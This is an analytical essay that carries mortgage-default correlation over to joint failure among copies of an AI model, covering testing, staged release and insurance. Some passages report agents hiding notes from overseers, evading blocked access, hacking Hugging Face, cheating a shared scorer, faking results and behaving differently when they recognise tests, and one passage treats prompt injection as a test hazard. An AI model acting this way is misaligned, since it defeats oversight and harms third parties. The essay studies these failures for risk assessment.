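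CDOs built from company debt performed better, which also suggests that the inputs were the problem. Their issuers paid the same agencies, which used broadly similar models for all kinds of CDO, so a general failure of incentives or of the copula should have damaged them too. But the historical data for company debt covered a much longer period than the data for subprime loans and included several recessions. Company deals were also more varied and avoided the housing slump, so better data can't explain the whole difference in performance.

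Worse lending is harder to rule out. In Cordell and colleagues' regression, CDOs from 2007 lost 47 percentage points more than those from 1999 and 2000, after adjusting for the types of assets they held. Like the loan models of Gerardi and colleagues, the regression can't distinguish a hidden decline in loan quality from the effect of falling prices.

Other errors had little to do with the calm record. An agency that ignores its own default standard, or overlooks a bond that appears in dozens of CDOs, doesn't need a longer history to correct the mistake. Some flaws in the models' form were also detectable in calm data. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* reports that the S&P and Moody's models for one highly leveraged kind of CDO, which did not hold mortgages, failed statistical tests even on data from before the crisis. The models underestimated how often credit spreads make extreme moves.

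None of these studies divides the $420 billion between causes, and an exact division may be impossible because the errors multiplied one another. The evidence that the benign window caused errors is strongest for two inputs, the default probabilities of subprime loans and the correlation between the bonds made from them. Errors in the default probabilities probably did more to make the BBB bonds look safe, while errors in the correlation probably mattered more in turning those bonds into AAA securities.

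A correct estimate of the correlation between the bonds might have prevented some subprime loans from being made, though it would not have stopped borrowers from defaulting on existing loans. From 2002 until late 2006, about 90 percent of BBB subprime bonds went into CDOs, and few issuers could have sold those CDOs without large AAA tranches. If CDOs had not bought the bonds, banks would have found it harder to finance new subprime lending. Cordell and colleagues consider this link important but say it will be hard to establish how much CDO demand contributed to the decline in lending standards.

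## Measuring joint failure of AI copies in pre-deployment tests

Mortgage analysts had to estimate default correlation from whatever conditions had occurred in the past. A company about to release an AI model has to estimate how often many running copies of it will fail together, but it can choose its test conditions. The mathematics of the two problems is otherwise nearly the same, and a set of tests can also turn out to cover only benign conditions.

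### Instances in place of loans

Just as borrowers are all exposed to national house prices, instances of a model can all be exposed to the same unusual type of input, faulty tool, or update. A scenario here means a task and the conditions around it, and q is the chance that an instance fails in that scenario. Instances of one model are identical, but they usually generate their answers partly at random, so one may succeed where another fails. If this randomness is independent between instances, two of them in the same scenario both fail with probability q².

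The overall failure rate, p, is the average of q over all scenarios, and the chance that both instances fail is the average of q². Putting these into the formula for default correlation gives

correlation = (average of q² − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = variance of q / (p(1 − p))

Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software reliability, reasoned in the same way about programs written by separate teams. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their reasoning to one AI model that writes code and another that checks it. If b is the chance that the writer introduces a flaw in a given task, and t is the chance that the checker misses it, then

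chance that a flaw escapes = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

Ghanem notes that the covariance can be negative if the two systems work in very different ways, which makes them less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. This can't happen with two copies that do the same task, because they have the same q in every scenario, so their covariance equals the variance of q, which is never negative.

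For example, suppose a steady model has a 1 percent failure rate in every scenario, while an uneven model has a 90 percent failure rate in 1 percent of scenarios and a 0.1 percent rate in the rest.

| | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1.0% |
| Chance that two instances both fail | 0.01% | 0.81% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.81 |
| Chance that at least two of three instances fail | 0.03% | 0.97% |
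| Failures among 1,000 instances in one scenario | About 10 every time | About 900 in one scenario out of 100, about 1 in the others |

Letting three instances vote removes nearly all of the steady model's failures and almost none of the uneven model's.

A company that tests the uneven model on 100 random scenarios has a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of drawing no dangerous ones. If it draws none, its tests would show a failure rate of 0.1 percent and no correlation. Running a thousand instances in each scenario would only make these wrong figures more precise. The company would need about 300 scenarios to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous scenario.

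The correlation applies only to instances that face the same scenario. If a thousand instances of the uneven model each face a scenario drawn independently, their failures are independent, and about ten fail. A national fall in house prices affects borrowers across the country, but an odd input may affect only one instance. The company therefore also has to know how often a condition affects many instances at once, as updates and faults in shared tools do.

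### More scenarios or more repeats

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied this measure to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps and use tools. They call it by its statistical name, the intraclass correlation. They also show how best to spend a limited number of test runs. If n is the number of scenarios and T the number of runs in each, then

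variance of the estimated average = (variance between scenarios) / n + (variance within scenarios) / (nT)

When the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the chance of missing the dangerous kind of scenario depends only on the number of scenarios. Suppose a company can do 1,000 runs of the uneven model. If it runs 10 scenarios 100 times each, it misses the dangerous kind 90 percent of the time. If it runs 500 scenarios twice each, it misses that kind less than 1 percent of the time. Running 1,000 scenarios once each would give the best estimate of the average, but the company couldn't estimate the correlation because it would have no two instances to compare in the same scenario.

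Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning, calculation or the use of tools. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6 percent correctly, with a correlation of 0.30 between runs. GPT-5 answered 44.2 percent correctly, with a correlation of 0.63. On the easier levels, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.75 to 0.77 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high correlation desirable because a single run then reliably shows how an agent handles a question. For a company running thousands of instances of an agent, a high correlation also means that when one instance fails a question, most of the others probably will too.

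These figures depend on the mix of questions as well as on the model. A set that contains only very easy and very hard questions produces a high correlation for almost any model. Jo (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons between models in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two models that succeed on the easy items and fail on the hard ones agree more often than chance, even if nothing else links them. Joint failures harm an operator whatever their cause, but a correlation measured on a benchmark won't hold in a deployment with a different mix of tasks.

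### Experiments with copies of one model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 retail and financial missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The tasks included applying a refund policy and checking a transaction against a limit, and fixed code judged the results. In 6,000 missions, both agents ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The first agent failed 39.4 percent of these missions and the second failed 37.2 percent. Both failed in 36.3 percent of them, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent, which gives a correlation of 0.92.

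Bad work from the first agent can cause the second to fail, so a shared weakness doesn't fully explain this correlation. When the researchers used Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Mistral Small failed only 5.9 percent of missions as the second. Errors passed on by the first agent therefore probably caused a large part of the joint failure in the original pairs. But copies also failed together without any handoff. In a separate design with fewer missions, two instances of Mistral Small worked without seeing each other's output, and when at least one failed, both did in 83 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the pairs with a handoff.

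In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on sets of 50 questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, had a strong effect on Llama. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly changed the accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from 71 to 62 percent. Part of that last drop in correlation came from the copies failing more often, which does not improve safety.

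Preference optimization, a training step that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer, also raised the correlation. Begin and colleagues found that it rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion. If a company measures the correlation before such an update, its estimate may be much too low afterwards.

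In both experiments, the models failed roughly a third of the time. Companies worry more about rare joint failures, and neither experiment shows how strongly those are correlated. At a 1 percent failure rate, the uneven model has a correlation of 0.81 and the steady model has none.

### From pairs to many instances

Begin and colleagues convert their correlation, r, into an effective number of independent agents:

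effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

where N is the number of copies. With r at 0.70, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent agents, and so are a thousand, because the result can't exceed 1/r. This is Moody's diversity score for a pool of identical securities under another name. The experiment agrees with it: in a simulated betting market, 40 copies of Llama were right 69.6 percent of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2 percent of the time.

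As with the diversity score, however, a formula based on pairs can't determine how often a large group fails together. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested estimating that frequency with the normal copula, the model that the rating agencies used. They constructed two cases with three agents each. In both, every agent succeeds 60 percent of the time and every pair succeeds together equally often. But all three agents succeed together 39.2 percent of the time in the case that follows the copula and 33.0 percent in the other.

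Bhardwaj and colleagues then simulated missions from the second case, fitted a copula, and calculated a lower limit that should have been at or below the true figure 95 percent of the time. The limit met this condition 36 percent of the time with 250 missions and only 1 percent of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number. They deliberately chose the least favorable case that matched the pairs, so the test shows that this error can happen but not how common it is.

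An AI company doesn't need the copula to estimate how often a small group of copies will fail together, because it can run the group and count. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions, and all four succeeded on 53.3 percent. Using only the results for single copies and pairs, the researchers could establish with 95 percent confidence that all four would succeed at least 24.6 percent of the time. Adding the results for groups of three raised this minimum to 41.2 percent. The method assumes nothing about how the failures depend on one another, but it assumes that future missions will resemble the test missions.

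### Replacing copies with different models

An operator can try to reduce joint failure by mixing models, though different models also share errors. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, the correlation was 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when both agents were Mistral Small, the odds of the second failing were about 780 times as high when the first had failed as when it had succeeded. This odds ratio fell to 130 when they replaced the second agent with a smaller model from the same company, and to 110 when they replaced it with a Google model. Changing the company as well as the model made no consistent difference.

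Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly using two public collections of their answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so their percentages can't serve as a correlation in the formula.

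*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest correlations between models from different companies. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events that had already been decided, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasters would have correlated errors. If two people choose probabilities at random between 30 and 70 percent for events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of about 0.95. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. These figures therefore don't show that models from different companies are more alike than copies of one model.

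*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides clearer evidence by repeating a well-known 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of AI model, coding tool and programming language. Each combination wrote one program, and 48 of the programs passed a screening of 200 cases.

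The 48 programs were run on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the expected number was about 3 and the actual number was 419. Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different companies' models and in different languages contained this mistake, although none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed.

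Ron and colleagues also let every trio of programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68 percent of trios never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. They conclude that using several versions is worthwhile even when failures are correlated. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst trio on 419. Trios that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, so nearly all of their failures must have come from the shared mistake. Combining programs averaged out the individual faults but not the common one, as happens in a large pool of loans.

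According to Ghanem, a second repetition in 2026 also found substantial joint failure. Neither the original experiment nor the one by Ron and colleagues tested identical copies of a program. If a company runs one of these programs on a thousand machines, all thousand copies fail on the same inputs.

### Shared tools and data

Instances can also fail together because of something outside the model. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, consider groups of AI agents that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. If an action needs three votes out of five and three of the agents read the same outdated monitoring data, that one fault can get the action approved. Using three different models wouldn't prevent this, nor would adding voters if the action still needs only three votes. Three copies of one model with separate data sources would be safer against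 this fault, though not against a weakness in the model itself.

He and Yu measure safety as the smallest number of faults that can reach enough voters to approve an action. An operator can calculate this from a map of which agents use which sources, without any record of past failures, much as analysts could have counted how often the same bond appeared in different CDOs. But the measure covers only the faults on the map. He and Yu prove that discovering another shared source never raises the count, so an incomplete map can overstate safety but not understate it. Their results are proofs and simulations, not tests of real models.

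Even when few failures have a shared cause, they can make up most of the failures that remain after voting. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three voting agents in which a fraction of failures has a shared cause that makes all three fail together. If each agent fails 1 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, the vote fails about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as with independent agents. Shared failures account for 0.10 of that 0.12 percent, and adding agents can't remove them.

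### Several hazards at once

Companies often test for one problem at a time. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested four hazards separately and together. They used 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps and added up to four things to each:

- a message from someone else that contradicts the user's instructions
- planted text that tells the agent to do something unrelated
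- a request for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve
- an error that leaves it unclear whether the agent's last action took effect

Sixteen models completed an average of 69.5 percent of the tasks without hazards and 31.3 percent with all the hazards present. Scores without hazards poorly predicted scores with them. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5 to 29.5 percent, while GPT-6 Astra fell only from 90.8 to 72.5 percent.

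The repeated runs also show joint failure between copies. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 29.5 percent success rate had applied independently to each attempt, all four attempts would have failed on 25 percent of the tasks. Instead, all four failed on 56 percent.

When the four hazards were tested one at a time, their reductions in the success rate added up to 67.3 percentage points, but together they reduced it by only 38.2. Some overlap is inevitable, since an agent can't fail the same task twice. But for every model, the combined loss was smaller than it would have been if the four losses were independent, so the hazards tended to cause failures on the same tasks.

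Adding up the results of separate tests would therefore overstate the total loss, but separate tests also miss some failures. Lia and Dipta found that 18.9 percent of the failures they detected with all hazards present appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. They call this an upper bound because they couldn't always observe the outcome directly. Chance probably contributes too, since an agent that avoided a mistake in one run might have made it in another.

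### The case for stress tests

Analysts in 2005 couldn't make house prices fall to see how subprime borrowers would respond, and historical records contained little evidence of it. An AI company can create such rare conditions in a test, for example by breaking a tool for every instance of its model. It can also repeat the same scenario a thousand times and change one condition while keeping the rest fixed, as Lia and Dipta did. It loses these advantages if it samples only ordinary tasks.

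Like the banks' house-price scenarios, stress tests measure how sensitive instances are to a condition, but not how often the condition will occur. In the next table, the uneven model's failure rates stay at 90 percent in dangerous scenarios and 0.1 percent in others, and only the share of dangerous scenarios changes.

| Share of dangerous scenarios | Average failure rate | Chance that two instances both fail | Correlation |
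|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.08% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.81% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 0.88 |

A stress test would reveal the 90 percent failure rate in every row, but not which row applies, and the chance of joint failure rises fiftyfold from the first row to the last. Unlike a mortgage analyst, the company has some influence over that chance, because it can give instances separate tools and data sources so that fewer conditions affect all of them.

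Testers also have to think of a condition before they can test it, and small details can change the result. In Lia and Dipta's experiment, agents lost 3.6 percent of their successes when planted instructions arrived by email and 24.3 percent when the instructions arrived by text message. A tester who had tried only email would have underestimated the loss by a factor of nearly seven. Combinations of hazards also soon become too numerous to test. Four hazards can occur in 11 combinations of two or more, and twenty hazards in more than a million. Lia and Dipta tested only the combination of all the hazards that fitted the task.

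### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently in a test, whereas house prices didn't depend on whether analysts were watching them. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested.

Test recognition is a worse problem for measuring joint failure than an ordinary gap in the tests. If one instance of a model recognizes a test, the others probably will too, so recognition is a common factor, and these tests all sample its benign state. Suppose a model fails in 0.1 percent of the scenarios it recognizes as tests and in 20 percent of similar scenarios that it takes for real work. However many recognizable tests the company runs, they will show a failure rate of about 0.1 percent. The company can detect the higher rate only if some of its tests resemble real work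 closely enough for the model to treat them as real.

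## What a calm early deployment shows about AI joint failure

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so a company also needs to know how its model performs in real use. If many copies have worked for months without failing together, the company has some evidence that they won't. The strength of that evidence depends much more on how many different conditions the copies have met than on how many copies there are.

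### The bound from a record without failures

Suppose that all instances share each day's conditions, such as the latest update and the state of the tools they use, and that bad conditions make most of them fail on the same day. If each day independently has a chance p of being bad, a record of n days contains no joint failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

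upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a large number of calm days n, the upper bound on the daily probability of a joint failure is close to 3/n. After 100 calm days, the bound is about 3 percent, so the company can't rule out a joint failure about every five weeks. The bound is the same for ten copies as for a million, because the formula doesn't include the number of copies.

Conditions often last longer than a day. If the 100 days covered only ten distinct conditions, n is 10, and the bound for each new condition rises to about 26 percent. If the company made a million runs over the same period and treated them as independent, it would get a far lower figure.

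| What the company treats as independent | Number in the record | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million per run |
| Days | 100 | 3% per day |
| Distinct conditions | 10 | 26% per condition |

### Why a clean record can't reveal correlation

Suppose a company makes 10,000 runs a day for 100 days, and none of them fails. Each run might fail independently, with a chance of one in a million, or each day might have a 1 percent chance that all its runs fail, with no failures otherwise. Both explanations give a clean record about 37 percent of the time, so the record doesn't help us tell them apart. But the average failure rate is 10,000 times as high under the second explanation, and the correlation between runs on the same day is 1 instead of 0.

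Banks have this difficulty with loans to governments and other banks, which rarely default. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) applies the one-factor model to such loans. The model has three unknowns: the default probability, the asset correlation, and the common factor's correlation from one year to the next. The usual way to estimate them is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed record most probable. If nobody has defaulted, all three estimates are zero, because a default probability of zero makes a record without defaults certain. A single default barely helps. In an invented record of 125 borrowers over eight years, with one default in the last year, the estimated asset correlation is still zero.

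Tasche therefore assumes a correlation and calculates an upper bound on the default probability. The table gives his 90 percent bounds for a single year in which one borrower defaulted.

| Assumed asset correlation | 125 borrowers | 1,000 borrowers | 2,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.39% | 0.19% |
| 0.18 | 8.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.24 | 10.7% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

Having sixteen times as many borrowers reduces the bound by a factor of sixteen if defaults are independent, but by a factor of less than six if the correlation is 0.24. Tasche took 0.18 and 0.24 from the range that the Basel II rules set for company loans, and he admits that there is no convincing reason to prefer these values to others. An AI company has no such range to start from, and the experiments with copies of one model don't provide one, since those models failed about a third of their tasks.

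In Tasche's model, extra borrowers always add a little information, because even a good year produces some defaults in a large enough pool. In the example of the 100 days, extra copies add none, because no copy fails on a good day. A large clean record is therefore more informative if scattered small failures usually come before a joint one than if every copy works perfectly until some condition breaks them all.

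Tasche also proposes an estimate that doesn't require a confidence level. The analyst treats every default probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, then averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the record. For independent trials, the result is (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of failures and n is the number of trials. A hundred clean days give an estimate of about 1 percent per day, and ten clean conditions give about 8 percent per condition. The analyst still has to decide whether to count runs, days or conditions.

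Tasche's data on borrowers that Moody's rated investment grade show how a calm period can lead analysts to underestimate default risk. From 1990 to 1997, there was only one default in 14,911 borrower-years. Treating the borrower-years as independent gives a 95 percent upper bound on the default rate of about 0.03 percent a year. From 1998 to 2010, the actual rate was 0.14 percent a year, more than four times the bound, and 39 of the 53 defaults came in 2002, 2008 and 2009. Ending the first period in 1997 relies on hindsight, but an analyst working at the time would have had much the same record.

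### Narrow uses, new versions and late discovery

Early customers may give a model only a narrow range of work, and some conditions arise rarely. Suppose that on one day a year, a tax deadline overloads a tool that every instance depends on. A 100-day record has a 27 percent chance of including that day. If early customers don't use the model for tax work, the record can't include the failure.

A new version of the model at least partly restarts the history. If a company replaces its model every 60 days and counts only the current version's record, the 95 percent bound never falls below about 5 percent a day. The company can include the older record, but then it assumes that both versions fail under the same conditions. Mortgage analysts made a similar assumption when they applied the record of older subprime loans to riskier new ones.

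A company can also discover failures late. If it takes 90 days to discover a joint failure, a 100-day record is complete only for its first ten days, and the bound goes back up to 26 percent, this time per day. Insurers routinely face this delay and hold reserves for losses that have happened but haven't been reported.

OpenAI had trouble of this kind in 2026. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that in May, some of the agents OpenAI was training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, staff noticed this and blocked the access, but agents kept finding ways to reach the internet through May and June. In early July, their heavy use of the store caused an outage, and the managers who dealt with it did not know about the notes. Later that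 month, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. Someone reviewing OpenAI's records in June might well have concluded that staff had found a problem in May and fixed it.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, documented 44 smaller incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In each, AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or faking results. METR was studying agents that the developers used internally, so a record of customer use could have looked calm in the same months. A count of incidents doesn't give a failure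 rate without the number of runs, and it doesn't show how many failures shared a cause.

### Contagion and common cause in the Hugging Face incident

The attack happened during a test of the models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, not in customer use. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face.

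Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58 percent, but this share does not estimate correlation, because it comes from a single episode and so reflects only one value of any common factor. The agents also ran on at least two models. The 1,200 includes only agents that used the message board, so the share leaves out any in the test that never found it.

More importantly, the agents influenced one another. Failures can cluster because a common cause affects every instance separately, or because one instance's failure makes others more likely to fail (contagion). The two can produce the same share of failures but need different remedies. Blocking the agents' messages would have stopped nearly all of the attack if one agent started it and recruited the rest, but would have changed nothing if each of the 1,200 agents had a 58 percent chance of joining whatever the others did.

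Shivam reports that a single agent set up the main message board and that more than 50 others had found it within hours. Another agent became a coordinator and issued about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received its assignments, directly or through others. This is strong evidence of contagion, although the sample is too small to give a precise share.

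But many of the agents also believed that their tasks were impossible, which gave them a common reason to look for ways to cheat. They found ways to exchange notes in May and again after OpenAI rebuilt the software store, which suggests that the tendency was not limited to one agent. OpenAI's list of main causes, quoted by Engadget, includes both "persistence on seemingly impossible tasks" and "agents adopting goals from one another". The agents also shared the test's automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. Any agent that heard of this cheat could use it on any task, so the shared scorer made contagion easier.

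A low failure rate for single agents also offers little protection when agents can pass work to one another, because one willing agent may be enough. According to Engadget, some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. If each of 50 agents independently refuses a harmful task 90 percent of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is over 99 percent.

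In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), two Federal Reserve researchers treat contagion as a threshold problem. R is the average number of further agents that each participating agent recruits. If R is below 1, one starter leads to 1 / (1 − R) participants on average, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, recruitment can continue until few agents are left to recruit. The researchers also point out that agents may defer to one another more under stress, which can make them act together even if they run on different models. Replacing some copies with another company's model would not prevent that.

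Rerunning the same agents without any way to communicate would help separate the two causes. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, which would make this possible. The August investigation was much more limited. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one.

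In its technical report, OpenAI argues that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, since the company had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it is also the company's own prediction about a situation its customers have not yet faced. If all deployed instances depend on the same guardrails, a flaw in those guardrails would be another common cause of joint failure.

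### The case for staged release

A developer can accept all of these limits and still argue that releasing a model in stages is the best available source of evidence. Real users create conditions that no tester thought of, and a small first stage limits the damage. If a condition that makes every instance fail arises during a trial with 1,000 instances, it affects 1,000 instead of a million.

A clean record also rules out the highest rates of joint failure. If joint failures happened once a week on average, the chance of 100 days without one would be about 1 in 5 million. Staging updates can also reduce the correlation itself. If a company updates 1 percent of its instances first and waits before updating the rest, they are no longer all exposed to the same untested change on the same day.

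This argument is strong for faults that appear quickly and don't depend on the number of instances, but weaker for contagion. Suppose each agent that misbehaves has a 0.1 percent chance of recruiting any other agent it can reach. In a trial with 100 agents, R, the average number of agents each one recruits, is about 0.1, and any outbreak dies out almost at once. With 1,200 agents, R is about 1.2 and an outbreak can spread widely, which the trial could fail to reveal even if it ran for years.

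Attackers cause a similar difficulty. Nagaraj and Lee show that if the reward for breaking a model grows with the number of copies while the cost of the attack stays the same, a larger deployment attracts more effort. An attacker who has found a weakness may gain more by waiting until the model is more widely used. The calm first stage would then be a poor guide to the later ones, and the company would need tests with large groups of agents and deliberate attacks.

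### Insurance without a loss history

Insurers have to price AI failures with few past claims to work from. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the cost exceeds $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and fail only when it does, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

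With independent claims, the insurer would also learn their frequency quickly, since it would receive about ten in the first year. With the shared model, it has a 90 percent chance of receiving no claims for ten years. An insurer that cut its price after each quiet year would be charging its lowest price when the $1 billion claim arrived.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers of foundation models, the general models on which companies build their products, account for over 80 percent of deployments. At least one provider must therefore have more than a quarter of the market. They don't expect insurers to solve the problem by waiting for more claims, because the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months and old losses soon stop being a good guide. Their proposals include:

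- using scores from performance tests as a substitute for claims data when setting prices
- pooling reports of incidents from many insurers
- building catastrophe scenarios and tracking how many customers depend on each model provider
- excluding, for now, losses that start with a failure at the model provider

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, though many of the other contributors don't.

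Test scores can help an insurer tell reliable customers from unreliable ones, but they don't show how many will claim at once unless the tests put all of them under the same bad condition. Pooling incident reports across insurers would reveal frequent problems sooner, but if their customers use the same model, the reports still cover the same few conditions. A catastrophe scenario can show how large a joint loss might be, but someone still has to choose its probability, as the banks did for a fall in house prices.

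Excluding failures at the model provider protects the insurer, but customers won't make claims for failures their policies don't cover, so the claims history will look calmer than their actual experience. An insurer that later wanted to cover these failures could not use that history to set a price.

Some insurers already sell cover for AI failures, and others are adding exclusions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied on public materials, so their results describe what insurers say they cover, and actual policies may pay for less. One of their six conditions for insurability is that losses are independent enough for the law of large numbers to work. They conclude that dependence on a few foundation models is the clearest new obstacle, and that other AI threats mostly resemble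 familiar risks or need better security first. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't easily price a model provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

Trout and colleagues think that coverage limits for AI agent insurance could reach billions of dollars by 2030. For the largest disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by model developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. These arrangements can spread a joint loss across more people or a longer time without a good estimate of its probability, but the investors and governments that take on the risk would still need that estimate to judge whether they were being paid enough.

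### What transfers from credit risk

Nagaraj and Lee start from the standard formula for a bank's expected loss, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the debt that the bank loses, and the amount owed. Their version for an AI agent is

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity depends on how much of the harm people can detect in time and repair. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems that the action can affect. The paper gives the chance of at least one harmful action in a task of T steps as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step. With h at 0.1 percent, this is 9.5 percent for 100 steps and 18.1 percent for 200. The paper's claim that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the chance is therefore wrong under its own formula, which gives slightly less than double. The formula also treats the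 steps as independent.

The table summarizes their judgment of how well the main tools of credit risk carry over.

| Credit risk | AI agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability from past records | Chance of a harmful action | Partly, because cases are few and conditions change |
| One-factor model | One attack or fault that affects many agents | Yes |
| Working backwards from a disaster to its possible causes | The same method | Yes, and it becomes more important |
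| Spreading loans over many borrowers | Running many agents on one model | No |
| Holding capital against losses | Limiting what agents are able to do | No |

The mathematics of the one-factor model carries over to AI failures. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attack simultaneously makes harmful actions more likely, harder to repair and wider in reach. Expected harm is then 2.1 times the product of the three averages. Only 3 percent of the simulated tasks involve an attack, but attacks account for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee chose these inputs for illustration and call estimating realistic values the central open problem, so their work doesn't provide a value for ρ, which a clean record leaves unknown.

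Attackers are a good reason to distrust even the simple bound of 3 percent a day, which assumes that future days resemble past ones. Unlike house prices, which don't change in order to defeat a lender's model, attackers look for whatever a company's safeguards miss. A hundred days without a successful attack are weak evidence about an attack that somebody invents the next day.

Their argument about capital is less convincing as a general rule. A bank can hold money against loan losses because the losses are also in money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents can cause several kinds of harm with no common unit, and that no reserve can recover leaked data or reverse a destructive action. They are right about the harm itself, but capital can still pay for part of the consequences. Courts regularly award money for harm that nobody can undo, and insurers already sell cover for some AI failures.

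They also claim to prove that only prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to take the harmful action, works against irreversible harm. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action before it takes effect. That assumption may hold for an agent that can delete a database instantly. But if a bank holds every large payment for an hour before sending it, a reviewer can intercept the payment, and the proof doesn't apply. A company can check which of its agents' actions have such a delay without waiting for an agent to fail.
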